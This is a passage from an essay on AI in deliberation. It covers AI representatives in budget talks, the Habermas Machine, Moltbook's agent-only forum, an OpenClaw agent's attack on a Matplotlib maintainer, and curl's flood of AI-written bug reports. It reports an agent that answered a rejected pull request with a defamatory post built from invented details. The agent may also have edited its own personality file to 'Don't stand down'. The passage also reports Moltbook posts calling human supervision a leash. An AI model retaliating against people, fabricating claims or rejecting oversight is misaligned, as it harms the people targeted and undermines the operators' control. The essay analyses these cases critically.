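Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The representative did better on the ratings closest to trust. Participants thought it about as fair as direct discussion and generally agreed that it had represented their opinions accurately. But one participant complained that their representative had been "steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

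The paper reports that, based on one questionnaire, representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The figure is about 58% in the direct comparison of the three processes and about 40% in the ratings people gave during the discussions.

None of the processes included other people, so the study cannot show how AI representatives compare with human deliberation. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine that comparison, participants were evenly split. Participants revised their budgets somewhat less when an agent spoke for them than when they argued for themselves. This is a drawback if one purpose of deliberation is to let people change their minds.

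The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its principal's wishes if the principal told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, so a citizen's influence could depend on which company's model represents them. Unless organisers can enforce a limit of one agent per person, someone could also enter thousands of them, as campaigns have done with fake public comments.

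Agents may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues first had them draft policies in words, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a similar tendency when AI agents replayed discussions that people had held. A consensus among a thousand AI representatives therefore doesn't show that the people they represent would have agreed.

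### Agreement without understanding

The Habermas Machine picks the text that it predicts people will endorse. In Habermas's terms, this is action aimed at success, even if it is open and well meant. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all vote for the Saturday closure. Ben takes "reasonable access for businesses" to mean that customers can drive up to collect their carpets, while Ana takes it to mean that a delivery van can come before nine in the morning. They will find out on the first Saturday that they endorsed the same sentence but disagree about what it allows.

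Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine's design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. In a conversation, Ana could ask Ben what he means by "reasonable", but nobody in the group wrote the machine's statement, so nobody has made its validity claims or can answer for them.

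The reply is that members keep control of the text, because they criticise it, the machine revises it, and they can vote for the old version if the new one is worse. Human mediators also look for wording that both sides will accept. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their continuing disagreement.

This seems to answer the charge of manipulation well, but it answers the charge about understanding less well. Ben sends his critique to the machine, and Ana sees only a new draft. She may accept his amendment without learning that it came from a shopkeeper who fears losing his Saturday trade.

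People may also approve a statement because of who they think wrote it. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants trusted the machine partly because they thought it was objective, and may have misunderstood how much depended on its developers' choices.

There is some evidence on whether vague wording explains the machine's success. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by asking several readers whether a text permits particular cases. If x is the share who say yes, the disagreement on a case is

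4x(1 − x)

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. Asked whether a customer may collect a carpet by car at noon on Saturday, Ben says yes and the other two say no, so the score is 4 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 0.89. The average over many cases gives the ambiguity of the text.

Dong and colleagues applied this measure to the Habermas Machine's statements on eight topics. Vaguer statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that vagueness would not help a system win strong endorsement. But a language model simulated the readers, and its scores matched those of real people only moderately well (a correlation of 0.48) in the one area where the researchers compared them.

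Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the objection in a small experiment, reported in *Agora*. They asked 44 students to draft policies that would win as much predicted support as possible from 90 people whom an AI system had interviewed. All the students could revise their drafts and see how the predicted support changed, but only some could also listen to the interviewees explain their reasons. Those students rated themselves higher on taking other people's perspectives, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints. This suggests that people can pursue endorsement without learning much about each other, but the evidence is thin because the study was small and relied partly on self-ratings.

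Self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding. In the trial by Li and colleagues, people who reflected in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower than those who watched a video, probably because they had noticed how little they knew. The Deliberative Reason Index is a better measure because it compares participants' considerations with their preferences, but it does not test what participants know about each other.

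A more direct test would ask members, after the final vote, whether the statement permits certain cases and how they think each of the others would answer. Members could also write down an opponent's main reason and let the opponent judge whether they got it right. The vote would measure agreement, and the accuracy of the predictions would measure understanding. The cases should include some on which members differ, because if everyone agreed, a member could predict every answer correctly by assuming that the others think as she does.

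Researchers could then compare groups with an AI mediator, groups with a human mediator and groups that talk without a mediator. If the AI-mediated groups endorsed their statements most strongly but predicted each other's views least accurately, the objection would be right. A group might also vote its statement down even though its members could predict each other's views almost perfectly. They would understand where they disagree, but a system that maximises endorsement would count the result as a failure.

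## Moltbook, a forum populated by AI agents

Moltbook is a website modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. It has topic communities, threaded replies, upvotes and downvotes, and a karma score for each account. On Reddit's r/changemyview, features like these support real arguments between people. Moltbook gives some idea of whether the same features also produce discussion among agents that mostly have no disagreements to resolve.

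### How agents join

Agents typically reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, free software by the developer Peter Steinberger that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The owner has the agent install a "skill", a text file of instructions from Moltbook. The agent is instructed to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, the list of tasks that OpenClaw works through every 30 minutes. At each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries it out, which usually means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X, and then has nothing more to do. The agent gets no reward for taking part, but the instructions include the line "communities need participation to thrive".

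Posting on Moltbook began on 27 January 2026. Three days later the site became famous, and agents wrote about 57,600 comments in a single day (Holtz, 2026, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*). Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. But signing up took only one automated request, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only about 120,000 accounts posted anything in the first 40 days.

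Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes Meta's praise for the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory", which suggests that Meta cared more about helping agents find each other than about their conversations. The site seems to have kept growing. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

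### Measuring discussion

Several research teams have treated Moltbook as a network, drawing an arrow from one agent to another when the first comments on something the second wrote. Reciprocity is the share of arrows that are matched by an arrow in the opposite direction. Suppose Ana and Ben comment on each other's posts, Carla comments on Ana's, and Dan comments on both Ana's and Ben's. That makes five arrows. Only the two between Ana and Ben match each other, so reciprocity is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

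The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. It equals the sum of the differences between every pair of members, divided by the number of members times the total amount. If four agents have 0, 0, 2 and 8 karma, the differences add up to 0 + 2 + 8 + 2 + 8 + 6 = 26, and the coefficient is 26 / (4 × 10) = 0.65.

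Holtz collected data from the site's first 3.5 days, covering 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Most posts (94.6%) received a comment, typically within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Reciprocity, the share of links between agents that went both ways, was 19.7%. About a third of messages were exact copies of other messages, including thousands of advertisements for a cryptocurrency.

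In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts dated up to 4 February. They counted 496,921 direct comments on posts but only 19,580 replies to comments, or about one reply for every 25 direct comments. Reciprocity was 12.9%. The most common subject was the agents' own consciousness and identity, which accounted for 31% of the posts that the researchers classified.

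*Form Without Function* covers 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March, and compares Moltbook with figures from earlier research on human platforms:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 3.3% | 30–60% on Reddit, 22% on Twitter |
| Commented threads in which the original author takes part | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% of votes on Reddit |
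| Inequality in posts between communities (Gini) | 0.986 | About 0.85 on Reddit |

Karma was extremely unequal too, with a Gini coefficient that the paper gives as 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in another. Zerhoudi and colleagues say this exceeds even the most unequal human platforms, but they give no karma figure for any of those platforms. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and had written four posts.

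Votes also did little to discourage harmful content. The ten accounts that wrote the most material classified as toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Agents on Moltbook rarely argued with each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software trained on human debates to compare each reply with the message it answered. The software classified 64.6% of replies as having no argumentative connection to that message and only 0.01% as disagreeing with it. It may miss disagreement that agents express differently from people, but it would have to miss nearly all of it for Moltbook to resemble r/changemyview, where every direct reply must challenge the post.

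Because of spam, the site-wide averages make the behaviour of a typical conversational agent look worse than it is. One community accounted for 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of its posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. So about four in ten posts on the site were not meant to start a conversation.

### Why the figures differ

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found a reciprocity of 1%, far below what Holtz found at almost the same time.

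| Study | Period (2026) | Posts | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 19.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 4 February | 122,438 | Comments on posts and replies to comments | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | Comments on posts only, at most 100 per post | 1.0% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | Interactions between pairs of agents | 3.3% |

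Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. If Ana comments on Ben's post and he replies to her comment, Holtz records a mutual link. Price and colleagues record only a link from Ana to Ben, unless Ben also comments on one of her posts. So their 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of comments went unanswered.

They also had fewer than 40% as many comments as Li and colleagues, although they covered four more days. Missing data lowers measured reciprocity because a link looks mutual only if the dataset contains both directions. If a dataset captures 40% of links at random, a true reciprocity of 12.9% will measure about 5%.

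Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 3.3% of links are reciprocal, but they also report 18,855 reciprocal links out of 1,151,825, which is 1.6%. The 3.3% figure is right only if the 18,855 are pairs of agents, with two links in each pair.

Reciprocity probably fell after the first week, because turnover was high and agents that had left could not return comments. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% did neither in the last two days of the 40-day study. But the methods differ too much to say how far reciprocity fell.

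The human figures are not all comparable either. Twitter's 22% refers to users who follow each other, which takes one click, whereas a mutual link on Moltbook requires both agents to write something. Holtz's 19.7% therefore looks less unusual next to Twitter's figure than the later figures do.

The agents' interactions also seem unusually one-sided when Moltbook is compared with randomized versions of its own network instead of human platforms. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, took a snapshot of 17,417 accounts on 2 February and randomly rearranged the links, keeping each account's number of incoming and outgoing links the same. Nearly all patterns that connected three accounts, including those with mutual links, were rarer on the real site than in the random versions. A few hyperactive accounts therefore cannot fully explain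 the shortage of exchange.

The vote counts are less reliable. Price and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, and one post in their data had 886,840 upvotes. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger dataset, the highest count is 7,858. Moltbook may have removed inflated votes between the two data collections, but the early counts are weak evidence of what agents valued.

### Who was writing?

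The main doubt about all these studies is that people influenced what the agents wrote. Owners can tell an agent what to post, and early on, people could also post directly. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that a security flaw exposed the site's internal data and showed that Moltbook hardly checked whether an agent or a person ran an account. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a person exploited the flaw to write one especially dramatic post under an agent's name. Firstpost reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, found this human interference more interesting than the agents' humanlike talk.

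Some accounts were probably neither people nor agents in the usual sense. The busiest account that lasted to the end of the 40 days looks more like a simple script, because it posted or commented 58,995 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that no one ran a large group of agents, because almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent. This conclusion seems hasty, because the typical X account had no followers and 98.8% still had the default picture, so one person could have created many of them. Hou and Ji sensibly call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI, not a self-organising society of agents.

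Moltbook's instructions to agents also shaped their behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes to them. Until about 1 March, the checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their posts, which may be why so few returned to threads they had started. It did not include upvoting either. When a new version told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%.

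But the same version made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority. In the four days the researchers could observe, the share of threads in which the post's author took part did not rise (13.1% before, 12.7% after). Four days may be too few to show an effect, or the checklist may matter less than the paper suggests.

These comparisons also have no control group, and other things were changing at the same time. For example, the paper attributes an 83% fall in cryptocurrency promotion posts in the main community to a ban on them. But these posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7% of all posts there, so most of the fall came from a general drop in posting.

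### An empty form, or another kind of interaction?

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook reproduces the form of social media without its function. Holtz leaves open whether the site is "a Potemkin version of human sociality" or a different way of interacting. Li and colleagues lean towards the latter, suggesting that agents use the forum to retrieve information and have no reason to answer once they have read what they need. Some of the most prominent agents did offer practical help, such as tools for connecting to the platform.

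*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* finds that on Moltbook, as on human forums, a few posts attract most of the attention and interest fades with time. But Holtz points out that such patterns also arise in networks without social interaction. The similarities therefore don't establish whether Moltbook's agents interact socially.

The information-retrieval reading has some appeal. Zerhoudi and colleagues criticize the site because it rarely links to Wikipedia or scientific papers, but a language model already knows much of what Wikipedia contains. An agent might benefit far more from a post about how to fix a login error, and it could apply the fix without leaving a trace on Moltbook, as people often do with fixes they find on technical forums.

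None of these studies checked whether agents worked differently after reading a post, so this interpretation remains a plausible guess. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of agents the same faulty program, letting only one group read the forum, and comparing how often each group repairs the program. The interpretation also fits the practical posts better than the copied advertisements or the many posts about consciousness.

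Even if that is right, retrieving information is not deliberation, because deliberation requires speakers to answer objections. On Moltbook hardly any agents objected to a post, and its author had usually left the thread anyway. About 2,300 threads reached at least three levels of replies, but they made up only 0.5% of the threads with comments.

On the whole, Moltbook did not produce discussion. This doesn't show that agents are incapable of it, because these agents had routine tasks to do every half hour and nothing to decide. Anthis and colleagues also saw no real disagreement among agents representing citizens until they made the agents divide a limited budget.

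### How the agents describe humans

Discussion also affects which beliefs spread in a group. In *How Agents Represent Humans* (August 2026), Xu, Wu and Chang searched an archive of 1,084,831 Moltbook posts for generalisations about humans. The search returned 17,343 sentences, and the language model GPT-5.1 classified 5,248 of them as evaluations of humans' competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy.

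Competence was the subject of 68.5% of these evaluations, and most of those were negative. The agents typically complained that humans are slow, miss things and cannot check work at a machine's pace. A few posts went further, including one that described human supervision as a leash and a security vulnerability, and commenters agreed with it.

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that hostile language spreads. They found 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" and received comments. On 11 of those posts, commenters repeated the same kind of label. Five of these commenters had not used one before. The sample is tiny, and a commenter who repeats an insult may be objecting to it.

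The classification itself is fairly reliable. Three students labelled 280 sentences, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority label 90% of the time on whether a sentence generalised about humans and 76% of the time on which quality it was about.

But the sentences came from only about 1.4% of the posts, so the agents were not preoccupied with human failings. The search terms included phrases such as "humans do not" and "humans rarely", which may have skewed the results towards complaints. The study has no comparison with human forums, where people also complain about human stupidity. Above all, it cannot show whether a hostile sentence came from the model's training, the owner's prompt or a person posing as an agent.

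### Forums where people and agents mix

On an ordinary forum, many quick comments and upvotes are a fair sign that people find a post worth discussing. On Moltbook, agents can produce both with almost no discussion, so a forum that admits agents can no longer rely on these signals. Li and colleagues also worry that agents with different personas may still converge on the same agreeable replies.

Moltbook's agents had thousands of owners but followed the same checklist. If twenty agents like these praised a proposal on a neighbourhood forum, they might all be following one line in a shared file. Whoever controls such a file could change the agents' behaviour within half an hour.

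Agents on human forums may be less aimless than those on Moltbook. The accounts in the Zurich experiment wrote relevant replies and won deltas because the researchers had given them someone to persuade. Moltbook is also not evidence that agents drive people out of discussions, because nobody had relied on it for discussion before the agents arrived.

Moderators of forums used by both people and AI agents could check whether an account returns to its threads and answers objections. This would expose most of the accounts on Moltbook, but an operator could defeat the check by adding one step to the agent's checklist. Dropping a claim after a good objection and not repeating it in the next thread would be harder to fake, but a moderator would have to read both threads to notice it.

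## An AI agent's attack on a volunteer who rejected its code

OpenClaw, the software agents typically use to reach Moltbook, also lets people send agents to work on human projects. In February 2026, one such agent offered code to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and then published a personal attack on the volunteer who rejected it. His reasons had little to do with the quality of the code, and understanding them requires knowing how such projects work.

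### How open-source projects choose what to accept

Anyone may read, copy and change open-source software. Anyone may also propose a change to the official version by submitting a "pull request", usually on GitHub, a website that hosts the code of many projects. A maintainer, who is often unpaid, reviews the request, may ask for corrections, and either merges it or closes it. A mistake merged into Matplotlib can spread widely, since people download it about 130 million times a month.

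Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they rely partly on what they know of the author. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argues that the effort of contributing once protected this trust. Contributors had to join a mailing list, learn the project's customs and format their changes correctly, and most people who did so were seriously interested in the project. The effort also kept people out, so many projects tried to reduce it. Now a language model can write a pull request in seconds, but a person still needs as long to review one. This is a case of drift, because projects still invite changes from everyone but the invitation now has a different effect.

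Projects also have to find their next maintainers. Many label some easy tasks "good first issue" and leave them for beginners. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* describes these tasks as well documented, not urgent, and possible without a deep understanding of the code. Maintainers hope that beginners who start with these tasks will stay with the project.

### The attack

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun, and Longterm Wiki dates its GitHub account to 31 January 2026. About ten days later, it took up a good first issue that asked for a faster way to combine columns of numbers. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, it first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the slower function across 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed almost immediately because the replacement did not work for every shape of data. The agent then limited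 the change to three places it had identified as safe. It measured a 36% fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, explaining that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it, and the account did little to hide that it was an AI agent. Willison noticed that its profile had the crab and shrimp emoji typical of OpenClaw agents.

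The agent searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and published a roughly 1,100-word post about him. In it, the agent called him prejudiced and insecure, said he was protecting his "little fiefdom", and accused him of hypocrisy because Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up of his own. The agent then linked to the post from the closed request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh adds that it had looked up personal information about him elsewhere and presented invented details as fact. The agent's log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), has a heading "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned.

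Shambaugh replied on the request that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was so new. The agent apologised there and in another post, where it promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing", according to the blogger DeepakNess. It left the attack up and kept sending code to other projects.

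The attack did not get the code accepted, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is an impression rather than a count, but it is what one would expect if many readers saw only one side.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become part of "a persistent public record". His blog blocks AI tools, and he guessed that such a tool had made up plausible sentences when it could not open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

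### How far did the agent act alone?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests, blog about its work, and schedule most of these tasks itself. The agent ran on several models from different companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

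In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claims to have told the agent only "you should act more professional" once the complaints came in.

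The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw adds to the model's instructions. It contains the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". It has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. So either a person wrote a fairly combative file and paid little attention to the results, or the agent made itself more combative over time.

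Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the activity record, which he says shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He thinks the research and the long posts came too quickly for a person.

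This is good evidence that no human was posing as the agent, but much weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the post, because typing "write a post about him" takes five seconds and would leave no trace on GitHub. On whether there was an order, Shambaugh has to rely largely on the operator, who is anonymous and had a strong motive to play down their part. The apology and the lack of further attacks suggest that nobody was using the agent to stir up trouble for fun. The agent probably acted without an order, but a 75% probability may be slightly too high.

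Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, since easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. But the answer does affect predictions of how often such attacks will happen. If an ordinary file and some neglect were enough to cause this one, then anyone who leaves an agent running unattended could cause another, not only people who intend harm.

The attack was strategic action in the functional sense. When a volunteer stood in the way of the agent's goal, it switched from offering code to putting public pressure on him. Unlike the Reddit accounts in the Zurich experiment, the agent openly disclosed in its post that it was an AI agent and what it wanted, and some readers still agreed with it. The post depended on readers' trust only for the details the agent had invented.

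### Should maintainers judge only the code?

The agent's main argument was that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. For many changes this is a good argument. A program runs just as fast if a machine wrote it, and Shambaugh's own record showed that Matplotlib valued such improvements. (Comparing his 25% with the agent's 36% proves nothing, though, because they measure different pieces of code.)

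But the task was mainly meant to teach a beginner. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and he spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. That time is wasted unless a beginner learns something. Suppose a maintainer could fix a problem in one hour but spends three hours explaining it and reviewing a beginner's attempt. If one beginner in ten stays and later gives the project 100 hours of work, the project gains an average of ten hours of work for the two extra hours the maintainer spent. If an agent takes the task, the maintainer still spends three hours, and the project gets only a fix that the maintainer could have made in one.

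The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have merged the change anyway. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner's work on it would then have been wasted too. Another commenter replied that a beginner can learn from the explanation and do better next time. The first commenter also said that Shambaugh could have avoided the row by rejecting the code on technical grounds. This is partly right, since a technical reason is harder to call prejudice, but finding one takes a technical review, which is the work the rule is meant to save.

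Shambaugh also objected that AI agents are ephemeral, but this may change. An agent that kept good notes and maintained a piece of code for five years would be more useful to a project than most beginners, because most beginners leave, though it would still take the place of a person who wanted to learn.

The agent's argument has more force against Matplotlib's general rule. The contributing guide bars agents from opening requests or commenting on any task, however dull, although people may use AI to understand the code or get ideas. Matplotlib gives the limited capacity of its core developers as the reason for its restrictions. Judging on merit alone would be fairer if reviewing took no time, but a project that receives twenty requests and has time for five must choose which to read before it can know their merit. The author's record is only a rough indication of merit, but it is available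 before the review starts.

### Reputation without a lasting name

Shambaugh thinks the Ars Technica affair shows reputation working as it should. The outlet depends on its readers' trust, the reporter responsible apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters on the outlet's statement knew whom to be angry with. After the agent's attack, people could not identify who was responsible.

A simple model shows the difference. Let V be what someone's standing under a name is worth to them, and c what it would cost to build equal standing under a new one. A ban or a public disgrace then costs them at most

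min(V, c)

because they can always start again if that is cheaper. A maintainer who has worked under her own name for ten years has a high V and a high c. For an account that is ten days old, c is an email address and a few minutes. Misconduct pays whenever it brings in more than that, so a reviewer who applied Coleman's rule for placing trust would have to assume a low chance of good faith.

The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, learned this when they tried to stop careless AI-written reports of security flaws. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, presumably on people who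 used their real names. If Longterm Wiki is right, the Rathbun agent also suggested switching accounts, by closing its request and reopening it from a different one.

People used throwaway accounts long before they had agents, but an operator can also wipe an agent's memory, rewrite its personality or swap its model. After such changes, the operator may be the only one left to carry the bad reputation. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that identify agents, make them traceable to their operators and make the operators liable.

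The Rathbun account argued against holding operators responsible. In a comment that Shambaugh found confused, it asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have done much more than that, such as requiring approval for each blog post before publication. After Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, the account stopped posting.

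The attack was also unequal because Shambaugh, unlike the agent, had a lasting name. He wondered whether a future employer's chatbot would find the post and report that he was a bigot. He was better prepared than most people would be, since he knew how such agents work, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' records, and had hours free that day to write his own account.

### What curl learned about volume and quality

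Curl provides the best figures on what AI has done to an open-source project's workload. From 2019 it paid rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 because it had received so many worthless AI-written reports during 2025. Some of them took hours to check. AI was already useful to careful people by then. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes a Swedish news site's report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports made with AI's help.

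In March curl went back to HackerOne, the reporting service it had used before, and the junk reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were now better but arrived at about twice the rate of 2025. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of his post, adds that nearly every report showed signs of AI and that about 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards, which had given people a reason to submit bad reports in the hope of being paid. Models were improving quickly in the same months, and maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a poll that they saw the same trend.

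Better reports added to maintainers' work in one respect, because they have to fix real flaws but can dismiss nonsense. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In a passage Willison quotes, Stenberg writes that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, he describes a stretch of several days with about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for release.

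Curl responded by making all reports public from 26 October except those of high or critical severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity, so outsiders can now help to assess most reports and write the advisories.

### New rules for strangers

Other projects have changed who can contribute. Under Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch system, people can take part only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. Ghostty, another open-source project, is moving to invitation-only contributions. GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from established collaborators.

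In June 2026 GitHub added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once, with a list of trusted people who may exceed it (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit. Curl has set its limit at two, whether or not people use AI. Stenberg complained that many contributors were pasting in long AI-written explanations, perhaps because they did not understand the changes themselves.

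| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person must understand and submit each change | Matplotlib | Maintainers cannot easily see who did the work |
| No payment for security reports | curl | Skilled researchers lose a reward too |
| Someone trusted must vouch for a contributor | Vouch | Newcomers may not know anyone who can |
| Limit on open requests per outsider | curl | An agent can still send one request to each of hundreds of projects |
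| Minor security flaws discussed in public | curl | Attackers can read about them before there is a fix |

Maintainers seem to like the limits. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes one who says they made his team want to review requests again, although a company is unlikely to quote complaints in its own announcement. It also quotes a member of the OpenClaw project, which had to build its own bots to fight spam. The announcement says developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026. These figures count only accepted requests, so they show how much more code people are producing but not how much reviewers have to reject.

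Most of these rules make a new identity harder to establish, which raises c in the model above. GitHub also plans to automatically exempt people from limits if they have an older account or a previously merged pull request. Account age is a weak signal, since an operator can open a thousand accounts today and wait. A merged pull request is harder to fake, but a capable agent can get one by contributing good code and misbehave afterwards.

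Any rule that makes it harder to create a new identity also makes it harder for real newcomers to join. GitHub concedes that restrictions may fall hardest on first-time contributors who mean well. A student who knows nobody in the project has no one to vouch for her, and her first request looks much like an agent's. In *What does it mean to be a project that is welcoming*, a discussion among scientific programmers, one maintainer's list of ideas includes dropping the "good first issue" label, because other websites collect the tasks that carry it, and turning beginners away on the grounds that a project requires significant experience. Either change would protect the maintainers' time but hurt the people they hoped to train.

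Banning AI for beginners has drawbacks too. Participants in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* discussed whether SciPy, a library for scientific computing, should forbid first-time contributors to write code with AI. One participant supported discouraging it but thought a complete ban might be too strict, because AI can also help beginners navigate the code or check a change before a maintainer sees it.

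Newcomers to Matplotlib have an easier way to show that they are serious. They can attend a monthly online meeting or ask for help in a chat room, and they are asked in the guide to finish their first pull request before opening a second. A student can easily spare an hour for a meeting and might enjoy it, but the operator of an agent that contributes to two hundred projects would have to spend far more time, at least until agents can attend such meetings convincingly.

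### When refusing the machine does harm

The case for accepting work from agents is strongest for security flaws. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-made reports are now typically accurate, if too wordy, and that ignoring a real flaw because a machine found it would betray curl's users. Reports can be accurate even with a confirmation rate of 15–16%, since a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security risk. Unlike with a good first issue, users need a dangerous flaw repaired whether or not anyone learns from the work, and attackers can use the same models to find it.

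In late October 2026, one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in a service that Anthropic runs to scan important open-source projects with an AI system. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first message, on 5 November, listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The reports included ways to reproduce the problems and, in many cases, suggested fixes. If they turn out to be worthless, curl can complain to Anthropic and leave the programme. Matplotlib had neither option with MJ Rathbun. Someone at curl still had to read all 45 vulnerability reports, however, because knowing who sent them does not reduce the work of checking.

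## Job applications after writing became cheap

Employers, like open-source maintainers, have to choose among strangers before seeing much of their work. Cover letters used to help a little, because writing a good one took time. A language model can now write one in seconds, so employers may be less able to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

### How a letter can carry information

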